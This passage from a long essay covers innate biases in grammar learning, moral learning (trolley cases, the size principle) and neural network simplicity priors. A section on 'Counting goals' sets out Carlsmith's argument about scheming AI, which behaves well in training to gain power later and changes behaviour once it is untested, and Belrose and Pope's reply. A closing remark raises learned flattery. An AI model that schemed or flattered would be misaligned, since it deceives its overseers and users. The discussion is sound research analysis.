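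The binding results support them on the first point, since Transformers improved with more text while the 5-gram models stayed below chance. The experiments also support their view that an innate bias could look unfamiliar. A limit on the size of some numbers, a type of attention and a stack each changed which grammatical rule a network learned, though none of them is itself a rule about grammar. Something equally indirect in the brain could lead children to the hierarchical rule.

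The critics have a good case on the amount of data. The networks that handle questions well have usually had artificial sentences, far more text than any child hears, or help such as correct parse trees. Ordinary networks trained on speech to children favoured rules based on word order or particular words. Even with a wider mixture of text and ten times as many words, Transformers remained near chance on questions.

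These failures rule out the claim that any learner good at predicting speech will pick up the hierarchical rule. They don't show that children need innate knowledge of grammar, because children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversation, and any of these might help them recognise phrases. Sight can't be essential, though, because blind children learn language too. To refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for questions, a general-purpose network would have to learn the rule from roughly what a child hears, and none of these networks has done so.

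## Do children need innate moral principles to learn moral rules?

Some philosophers think children learning moral rules face much the same problem as children learning grammar. In 1971 the political philosopher John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of what is grammatical. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* (2007) names Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail as later defenders of the comparison. They hold that children are born with principles that guide moral learning, as Chomsky holds for grammar. Mikhail calls these principles a universal moral grammar.

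Dwyer and Mikhail start from moral distinctions that people draw although hardly anyone teaches them. Most people think it is worse to harm someone on purpose than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect, and worse to do harm than to allow it. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite evidence that children understand some subtle features of rules by age three. They also cite a study of family conversations in which parents seldom explained moral rules and mostly taught them by saying things like "no!" or "don't!" A child who hears "Don't!" has to guess whether the rule also covers accidents, side effects and failures to help. Dwyer and Mikhail conclude that children couldn't learn such fine distinctions from such thin evidence without innate help. Mahlmann (2023) still relies on a version of this argument in *The Mentalist Theory of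 Ethics and Law*.

In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) asked 125 adults whether various actions were permissible. The adults largely agreed in their judgements, but justified them in very different ways and consistently failed to state principles that would explain them. Mikhail and colleagues reasoned that people don't explicitly teach principles they are unaware of, and proposed that these principles come from an innate faculty. But children might learn such principles from how adults react to particular actions, just as they learn what "dog" means without hearing a definition.

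### What would a child have to learn?

The standard examples are trolley problems, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the footbridge case, a bystander can save them only by pushing a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think this is wrong. Yet most people would allow the bystander to pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Both actions kill one person and save five, so anyone who only counted deaths would judge them the same way.

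Mikhail explains the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. He and his colleagues think people represent an action as a tree of smaller actions and effects. In the footbridge case, the branch that leads to saving the five includes the harm to the man. The bystander pushes him, he lands on the track, and the trolley hits him and stops. In the side-track case, turning the trolley is enough to save the five, and the one death is on a separate branch.

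To apply the doctrine, a child would have to identify the bystander's goal, separate the steps towards it from the by-products, and recognise that some steps, such as battery, are wrong in themselves. According to *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez 2018), Mikhail thinks it implausible that anyone becomes sensitive to such abstract properties through instruction or learning.

But the two cases don't show that people follow the doctrine, because another principle that researchers have proposed also permits the switch and forbids the push. On this principle, harm is worse when someone inflicts it at close range and by muscular force (listed in *Are Trolley Dilemma Judgement Mechanisms Evolutionary Adaptations?*, Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili, 2018). The two principles conflict in a third case, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised. In it, the side track loops back to the main line,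 so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits a large man on the loop.

| Case | Does saving the five require hitting the man? | Does the bystander push him? | Usual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | No | No | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Loop | Yes | No | Some people are more uneasy than about the side track |

Thomson's report of the reactions gives the doctrine some support, but much less than the footbridge case seems to. Pullum and Scholz asked linguists to say exactly what children know before claiming that children couldn't have learned it. Researchers who study trolley cases still disagree about what adults know.

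Emotion might explain the difference without any principle. In 2001 Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains and found that areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge than cases like the side track. But Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found a parallel difference in people's judgements of versions with as little emotional force as possible. Emotion may strengthen the judgement, but something like a rule also seems to be involved.

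### How a few scoldings could favour a narrow rule

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could learn these distinctions by the size principle, which favours the narrower of two rules when both fit the same examples. Suppose a teacher scolds a girl for scribbling on the classroom wall. The class could infer either of two rules:

- An act-based rule forbids children to scribble on the wall.
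- A consequence-based rule requires them to keep the wall free of scribbles, so they must also stop one another and wash off any marks they find.

A child scolded for scribbling could infer an act-based rule against scribbling or a consequence-based rule against causing scribbles or letting them appear or remain. Scribbling breaks both rules, so the scolding fits both. But if half of all violations of the consequence-based rule would be failures to stop someone or clean up, each scolding for scribbling is twice as probable under the act-based rule, and four scoldings favour that rule by 16 to 1. A child who accepts the act-based rule distinguishes doing from allowing, although nobody has mentioned the distinction.

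The same reasoning applies to side effects. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and one who makes a classmate cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if children hear complaints only about intended harms, the size principle favours the narrower rule against intended harm. May also reports that, in recorded conversations, adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

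This inference depends on how the child's examples arise. A teacher easily notices a child with a crayon but may never notice one who watched and did nothing. If teachers scold only what they notice, the class will hear about scribbling whether or not the rule also covers bystanders, so the children can't learn anything from the absence of scoldings for bystanders. To make the inference, they have to assume that the teacher would have complained about bystanders if the rule covered them. They also need some reason to ignore even narrower rules, such as "don't scribble on the wall in red", which fits equally well if every crayon so far was red.

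### One violation was enough

In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and had to work out what it prohibited. They inferred that the rule was act-based from a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome.

The size principle doesn't easily explain this, because its effect grows with repeated examples. In the classroom example, one scolding would raise a child's confidence in the act-based rule from 50% to only 67%. Children learning words behave as the principle predicts. In a study Lopez describes, three- and four-year-olds took a new word to mean dogs in general when they heard it for one Dalmatian, but only Dalmatians when they heard it for three. But participants learning rules chose the narrow reading after one example, so they probably favoured act-based rules before they saw it.

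Nativists could say that this prior is innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people acquire it as an overhypothesis, a general expectation formed from the rules they have already learned, most of which are act-based. They tested whether experience with other rules could change what people expect of a new one:

- Participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new one also prohibited allowing the outcome.
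- Other participants learned one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to think that the next would be consequence-based too.
- In the last study, participants read examples of laws and then learned a new rule. Some of them read about strict-liability laws, which people can break by accident, and these participants were more likely to think that the new rule covered accidents.

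The results show that people form expectations about rules and can revise them quickly, and the revision seems too quick for a simple tally of past experience. Someone who had learned 100 act-based rules and no others, and who weighted every rule equally, would expect the next to be consequence-based with a probability of about 1%. Three consequence-based rules would raise this to only about 4%. Participants probably treated the rules in the experiment as a separate group, as a child might treat the rules at a new school.

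The studies can't show where the original bias came from, since people could also revise an innate preference after seeing evidence against it. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that the bias might be learned. A better test would compare children who have grown up with different proportions of act-based and consequence-based rules, ideally before they have learned many of either.

The overhypothesis also doesn't explain why most rules are act-based in the first place. In *Rational rules*, his 2021 book on moral learning, Nichols suggests that such rules suit human purposes better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. May points out that a nativist could use the same advantages to explain why evolution favoured an innate preference for act-based rules.

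### Ribbons on an island

A later experiment tested whether learners use the size principle to infer whom a rule applies to. Many moral rules cover only some people. Partington and colleagues mention the Mbuti of central Africa, who thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Psychologists often attribute such rules to an innate or early bias towards one's own group, but a learner who saw only members of one group get into trouble might infer a narrow rule without that bias.

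Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island where two kinds of creature lived, Hibbles and Glerks. As Fu (2023) describes in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, 35% of each group wore ribbons. The adults saw four violators, all wearing ribbons and all from the same group. If the rule applied to everyone, this would be a bigger coincidence the smaller that group was. For a learner with no initial preference, who assumes that the violators are a random sample of those breaking the rule, the odds would be:

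| Violators' group as a share of the island | Odds that the rule covers only that group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

The adults' answers depended on the group's share, as the size principle predicts, but the adults chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased learner would. When the two groups were equal in size, the adults no longer clearly favoured the narrow rule, although the odds were still 16 to 1 for it. This suggests that they started with a fairly strong preference for inclusive rules, which is the opposite of a tribal bias.

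Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used the statistical evidence, but those aged five and six judged that the rule applied to everyone, whatever the evidence. The younger children's result is a problem for the learning account, because children seem to grasp other subtle features of rules by age three. However, the younger children did show some sensitivity to the evidence when they explained their answers in their own words, so the task may have underestimated their ability.

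Fu objects that a rule about ribbons isn't a moral rule, and that detecting a community's rule is different from adopting it. A visitor to the island could correctly work out that the islanders follow the rule without caring who wears a ribbon. Fu also doubts that people are natural Bayesians, since they often misjudge probabilities and resist new evidence against beliefs that matter to their self-image. This last objection seems stronger against Bayesian accounts of how adults change their convictions than against accounts of how a child first learns a rule.

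Other experiments bear more directly on how children acquire values. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) told seven-year-olds about unfamiliar actions that didn't seem to hurt anyone. The children became more likely to call an action wrong after an adult spoke of it with disgust or anger, and a statement of principle had an even stronger effect. Making the children feel disgusted had no such effect. Rottman (2020) later found that stories and adults' statements could lastingly change children's preferences about fair sharing, and that appeals to reason and to emotion worked equally well.

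### Mikhail's objections

Mikhail thinks Nichols's theory is the most creative reply to moral nativism so far, but he makes three main objections to it. One is that Nichols oversimplifies what children must learn. Besides rules against theft or assault, children acquire principles of excuse and justification, such as self-defence, duress and honest mistake. He also lists the duty to rescue and the prohibition of unreasonable risk, which require comparing what someone did with what that person could have done instead. He finds nothing in the book or its experiments that shows how a child could learn any of these from examples.

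This fairly describes what the experiments leave out. Testing whether a rule covers only what people do or also what they allow is far from a theory of negligence. May likewise observes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain rules with a wide scope too. Nichols can reply that children learn a wider rule when they see people get into trouble for carelessness. Children also hear excuses on the playground, where "I didn't mean to" and "she hit me first" often affect who gets punished. That evidence might be enough for them to learn a rough version of these principles, and it isn't clear that they know more than that.

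Mikhail also objects that Nichols shows only how children might learn moral rules, whereas nativists claim that such learning is improbable, not impossible. He is right that a possible method needn't be the one children use. But nativists then have to explain why such learning is improbable, and pointing out that the principles are abstract isn't enough. Hierarchical structure is abstract too, yet Perfors and colleagues' learner detected it in an hour of conversation. To make a moral argument comparable to Legate and Yang's, nativists would need to count how often children see adults treat intended harms differently from side effects.

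Mikhail's remaining objection is that Nichols takes for granted the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, as well as the list of possible rules. Perfors and colleagues faced the same complaint about including hierarchical grammars in their list, and Nichols could give a similar reply. Children need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand what people are doing, even when no one is doing wrong, so these concepts could be innate without being moral principles. The concept of wrong is harder to explain this way. Games and school routines could teach a child what it means to break a rule, but Nichols would still have to explain how some rules come to seem binding even when no authority enforces them.

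### Is the moral argument stronger than the grammatical one?

The moral argument looks weaker, mainly because children receive much more direct evidence about morality than about grammar. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, but they often tell children they have done something wrong, and Rottman's experiments show that a few words can change what a child thinks is wrong. Adults may also reveal distinctions they never state. Lopez suggests that a child may get a harsher scolding for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share, which would give the child evidence that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

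There is some evidence for simpler innate tendencies. *Origins of Moral Psychology* quotes the psychologist Kiley Hamlin, who found that infants in their first year judge others by their behaviour, and argues that at least some aspects of morality are innate. But a preference for helpful characters is far less specific than the doctrine of double effect. A child who started with that preference, or with distress at other people's pain, would be biased towards some moral rules over others without having any innate rule.

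Disagreement between cultures doesn't refute moral nativism, since Chomsky's theory of innate grammar also allows languages to differ. Conversely, Prinz (2007) argues in *Is Morality Innate?* that although people everywhere seem to have moral rules, this doesn't show that morality is innate. Studies have found similar patterns of trolley judgements in very different cultures, though Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili notes that people agree with each other more in some cultures than in others. Speakers of a language agree almost unanimously about which questions are grammatical, and nativists can cite this as evidence. Moral judgements vary more, even among neighbours, so an innate moral grammar would have less agreement to explain.

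Adults also revise their moral rules in ways they rarely revise their grammar. May describes how American attitudes to gay people changed within a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations. He thinks one important reason was that people learned that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay, and couldn't reconcile that love with their disapproval of other gay people. The size principle doesn't explain this change, because these people were resolving a conflict between values they already held. The change is also hard to explain with a fixed moral grammar.

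## Do neural networks favour simple solutions, and would simple values be good ones?

Researchers can give a neural network random weights and record how it behaves before any training. This is something like finding out what a child would think about right and wrong before having any experience, which nobody can do.

### What random weights compute

Take a very small network, a single artificial neuron that decides whether to buy a product. It has two inputs, "cheap" and "local", each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third weight that doesn't depend on the product, and buys if the total is above zero. If we draw all three weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron follows these rules:

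| Rule | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| Buy everything | 27.7% |
| Buy nothing | 27.7% |
| Buy if cheap | 4.8% |
| Buy if local | 4.8% |
| Buy if cheap or local or both | 4.2% |
| Buy only if both cheap and local | 1.5% |
| Eight other rules together | 29.4% |

Each rule occupies a region in the space of possible weights, and some regions are much bigger than others. A large positive third weight makes the neuron buy everything, almost regardless of the other two weights. "Buy only if both" needs a more precise balance of weights, so that the two features together are enough but neither is enough alone.

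Suppose the training data show a shopper bought every product that was both cheap and local, and rejected every product that was neither. Four of the rules fit these data. If we keep only the random draws that fit, "buy if cheap" and "buy if local" each get 31.5%, "cheap or local" gets 27.4% and "only if both" gets 9.6%. These shares are the neuron's posterior, and its prior came entirely from the sizes of the regions.

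Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this prior in a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network had seven yes/no inputs and two layers of 40 neurons. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from inputs to answers, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. Instead, some appeared many times, and the pattern suggested that the probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude.

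The common functions all had short descriptions. No program can compute the shortest description of every function, so Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured how well the string compressed. The results fitted a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here *P(f)* is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, *K̃(f)* is its approximate description length, and *a* and *b* are constants for the network. If *a* is 1, the bound halves with every extra bit of description length, like the prior that Goldblum and colleagues use. The same bound describes many other processes that turn random inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA sequences into shapes. The bound doesn't prove that a process favours some outputs over others, only that any strongly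 favoured outputs must be simple, so the measurements were needed to show whether networks favour some functions.

### How strong does the bias have to be?

Valle Pérez and colleagues couldn't show that this bias was what made networks generalise well, because they had no way to change it much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. In networks with a certain activation function, drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained one network whose starting weights had a spread of 1 and another with a spread of 8 on the same 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested both on the rest.

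About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test. The network with the narrow spread did much better than the other when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was complex.

Even the weaker bias, in the wide-spread network, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of description length. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions have about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this in the narrow-spread network. But if the probability falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions that are 100 bits more complex are about a million times as likely in total,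 and the learner will usually pick one of them.

So a bias can strongly favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce complex functions most of the time. But the function that the narrow-spread network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. A network meant to learn a value with many exceptions might therefore learn only the general rule.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

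Developers train a network by starting from one random draw of weights and improving it with an optimiser, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how much using an optimiser changes the result. They trained a network a million times on the same 10,000 images, from different starting weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 other images.

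There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images of digits as odd or even. Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely ordinary training was to produce each labelling, and how likely each would be if someone instead drew weights at random and kept only those that fitted the training images. Random sampling would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The match was also close for other architectures and for other data, such as film reviews and pictures of clothes.

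This is good evidence that, on these tasks, most of the bias comes from the sizes of the regions rather than from SGD. A factor of ten is small compared with the 30 orders of magnitude in the experiment, but for the shopper's assistant it could turn odds of 9 to 1 into roughly even odds. The networks also started from random weights, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning from weights shaped by earlier training. Mingard and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond any initial preference for simplicity.

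### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

All the functions in these experiments fitted the training data perfectly. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, also covers solutions that fit slightly worse. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to argue that training can favour the wrong values even when the data clearly support the right ones.

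The theory gives each solution a score called its free energy, and a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest:

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss on them, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's effective complexity. We can picture each solution as the lowest point of a basin in weight space, where height is loss. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A broad basin has a low λ, because the weights needn't be precise. After *n* examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the minimum have little probability left. The remaining volume is therefore about (1/*n*)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log *n*.

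In a classical statistical model, where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be far lower in a neural network, because many combinations of weights compute the same function.

Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 5 and an accurate one has a λ of 20, and the simple one's loss is higher by 0.01 per example. The simple solution wins as long as 0.01*n* is less than 15 log *n*:

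| Examples | Cost of the extra loss | Saving from simplicity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 104 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 138 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 200 | 149 | Accurate |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 173 | Accurate |

The learner's preference switches to the more accurate solution at just over 14,000 examples. Because these scores are logarithms, the preference is strong at almost any other number of examples. At 10,000, the learner favours the less accurate solution by e³⁸ to 1.

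A loss gap of 0.01 could arise if the two solutions disagreed on one example in 300 and each disagreement added about 3 units to the simple solution's loss. The learner would then need to see nearly 50 examples on which they disagree before it preferred the accurate solution. If they disagreed on one example in 30 instead, the gap would be 0.1, and the learner would switch after about 1,000 examples in total. Developers can therefore shorten the period in which the learner prefers the wrong solution by adding examples on which the two disagree.

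If the data are completely ambiguous, the gap is zero and the simple solution is favoured at every *n*. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the odds in its favour by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. For the shopper's assistant, the odds stayed the same through a thousand ambiguous purchases because it had only two fixed hypotheses. Here each solution is a region of weights, and more examples eliminate a larger share of the region around the complex solution than of the region around the simple one.

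### Would the simple value be the wrong one?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together determine exactly one way to behave. A model that follows all of it must represent many rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies in most training cases could be much simpler and raise the average loss only slightly, because the cases it gets wrong are rare. The free-energy formula implies that training could then settle on the shortcut, at least for a while. The researchers add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which sacrifices some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

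*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes a similar case for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If evolution took millions of years to solve a problem, a trivial solution that seems to work probably relies on an accidental pattern in the training data. The paper suggests training a small network on the same data to detect such shortcuts.

The formula doesn't imply that the simple value will be bad. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which Transformers first approached a simple solution that generalised and later moved to a complex one that memorised the training tasks. The theory predicts this order, but here the simple solution was the better one. The experiment also supports Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' assumption that longer training affects SGD in much the same way as more examples affect a Bayesian learner,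 though they accept that this isn't true in general.

Their argument also requires the right value to have a higher λ than its rivals, and nobody has measured this for any realistic pair of values. That requirement seems plausible for a network that has to learn every moral distinction from scratch, but it is less clear for a language model that already represents many of them because it needed them to predict what people write.

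### Counting goals

Other arguments about which goals training will produce rely on how many goals would lead a system to score well. The best-known example concerns scheming, where an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith argues that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to do so. Since more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

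Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with one, unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of the argument.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost all functions that get those 992 sums right get most other sums wrong, yet networks trained this way do learn to answer new ones. Networks can also fail to generalise, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new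 data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalise well.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, four rules fitted the training data of the neuron that buys products, so counting rules gives "only if both" a probability of 25%, while counting weights gives it 9.6%.

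Belrose and Pope are right about the strict counting argument, which assumes that all goals are about equally likely without giving a reason. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the learner that treated all functions fitting the training data equally did no better than chance. But the same line of research supports counting weights instead of goals. If training resembles a random draw of weights, the probability of getting a schemer is roughly the share of well-performing weights that produce one. Neither Carlsmith nor Belrose and Pope have an estimate of that share, which could be tiny or close to one.

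The comparison with addition also has a weakness. A network that has only memorised its training sums fails on new ones, so anyone can test whether training avoided memorisation. A schemer would do well on any test it couldn't distinguish from training, so good results on such tests don't show that training avoided producing one.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. The count makes most sense if a system has something like a slot for its goal, where training could put any of many goals. They think such a design would be inefficient, and that a goal is just a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour. They would predict a system's goals from the behaviour illustrated in its training data. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't help when the data illustrate two patterns equally well, and they acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns a system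 will follow in unfamiliar situations.

Simplicity also comes into this dispute, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument because the saving seems small to him. But it is hard to say what counts as small. Ten bits is almost nothing compared with the size of a large network, but under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a goal that is ten bits simpler is about a thousand times as likely. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested.

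### Simple in which language?

Belrose and Pope also object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If a language gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling a hypothesis simple just means that it is likely. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain mathematically in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior can be treated as a preference for simplicity, because we can always invent a code in which a hypothesis with probability *p* has a description of about log₂(1/*p*) bits.

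This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Boolean experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues used standard measures of complexity that they hadn't designed to fit the network's biases, and several different measures gave similar results. No comparable set of measures exists for values such as honesty or thrift.

One ambitious response is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts by averaging over all possible computer programs and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Changing the programming language changes each length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough data, this amount stops mattering. But it can easily exceed the few bits by which two values differ in length, and more ambiguous data never offset it because they fit both values equally well.

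In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that Solomonoff's method is universal in any useful sense. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer could run, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than one half. A computer could generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns to predict it. So no computer program can learn every pattern that a computer can produce, and Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg also questions whether the method provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

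Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method is an ideal that no computer can run, and try to solve the problem of language by giving up on absolute simplicity. They propose that a learner should favour whatever is most accessible from its "information vantage point", meaning everything it already has available. Someone who wants to pass on *Hamlet* to a stranger may have to send the whole play, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who owns a copy. They then prove a limit on how much better any rival predictor can do:

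$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le MI^q(p{:}x) + c$$

The left side is the extra loss on the data *x* from using Solomonoff's method, with access to the information *q*, instead of a rival program *p*. On the right, *MI* is the amount of information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* doesn't, and *c* is a constant. A rival can therefore do much better only if someone has already built information about the data into it.

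This is a good answer to the question of which language to use, but it helps less with values. The theorem limits the total loss over a whole sequence of predictions, so a learner could predict thousands of purchases almost perfectly and still be wrong about the one purchase that distinguishes "prefers cheap" from "prefers local". Accessibility also depends on what the learner has encountered before. It can therefore explain why an assistant expects people to care about price, but it doesn't show that they do. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether real networks favour short programs in general, or what practical training methods do with such a bias.

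What counts as simple for a pretrained language model would depend partly on what it learned from human writing. Such a model might be able to represent "be honest" very briefly, much as someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can refer to the play by its title. But people have also written a great deal about flattery, so the model might represent "say what the listener wants to hear" just as briefly.

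## Does the bias come from the architecture or from the starting weights?

Anything a language model has learned from human writing before fine-tuning is in its weights, because pretraining doesn't change its architecture. To find out how much bias starting weights can hold, researchers have kept an architecture fixed and searched for starting weights that make it learn in a particular way.

### Choosing where training starts

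The usual search method is meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns the next one faster. A common version, called MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a task and copy the network.
2. Train the copy on a few examples of the task.
3. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
4. Discard the copy, and adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would do better on the test.

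If θ stands for the starting weights and α for the size of a training step, a copy that takes one step ends up with the weights

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Meta-learning looks for the θ that gives θ′ the lowest average test loss across the tasks.

Suppose a network has only one weight, and each training step halves the distance to the best value for the task. If the best values for a family of tasks are 9 and 11, a network that starts at 0 needs five steps to get within 0.5 of either. Meta-learning would move the start to 10, and then one step is enough. But for a task from another family with a best value of −10, the network that starts at 10 has twice as far to go as the one that starts at 0.

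In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (2020), McCoy, Grant and colleagues used artificial languages with different rules for dividing words into syllables. In one, no syllable can end in a consonant, so "un" becomes "u-ne". They meta-trained an LSTM on 20,000 such languages, then gave it 100 examples from each of 1,000 new ones. It got 98.8% of further words right, while the same architecture with random starting weights got 6.5%. According to Bencomo and colleagues, the randomly initialized network needs roughly 20,000 examples.

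The starting weights also determined how the network handled cases that the examples left open. In one test, the training words all consisted of a vowel and a consonant, and the language added another consonant at the front. These examples don't show what happens to a word that is just a vowel, but every language in the family that adds a consonant to the first kind of word also adds one to the front of a lone vowel. On tests of this kind, the meta-trained network did well and the randomly started one did poorly.

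This bias was soft. The meta-trained network could still learn languages with different syllable preferences, but it needed 5.6 times as many examples for them. The randomly initialized network needed 1.2 times as many. The bias also had a limited range. The meta-training words had at most five sounds, and the network got only 59% of six-sound words right.

### Transferring a Bayesian prior

The choice of tasks determines the bias, so a researcher who can write down a prior can try to transfer it to a network. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) began with a Bayesian learner of formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The learner builds its rules from a short list of operations, such as repetition, and its prior favours rules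 that use fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from a prior of this kind and meta-trained an LSTM on them for 25,000 rounds.

They then tested the LSTM on 56 other languages. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week for each language, while the LSTM took five minutes at most. This speed made it possible to train the LSTM on 8.6 million words of speech to children, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian learner.

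On English, the transferred bias made little difference overall. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported a perplexity of 19.67 with the transferred bias and 19.75 without it. The bias helped more in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. This is how a prior should behave, since priors matter most when data are scarce. The transfer worked less well in Transformers than in LSTMs, so the architecture affected how well the starting weights could hold this bias.

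In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the LSTM acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas the LSTM only starts from good weights, and nothing in its later training keeps it near them. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on small sets of examples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for 55, it fitted the training strings better but predicted new strings worse, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

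Well and colleagues also tested a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the LSTM got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's test, which uses only the 25 most frequent strings. But on strings with more than 38 As, it always got the end wrong. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works at any length.

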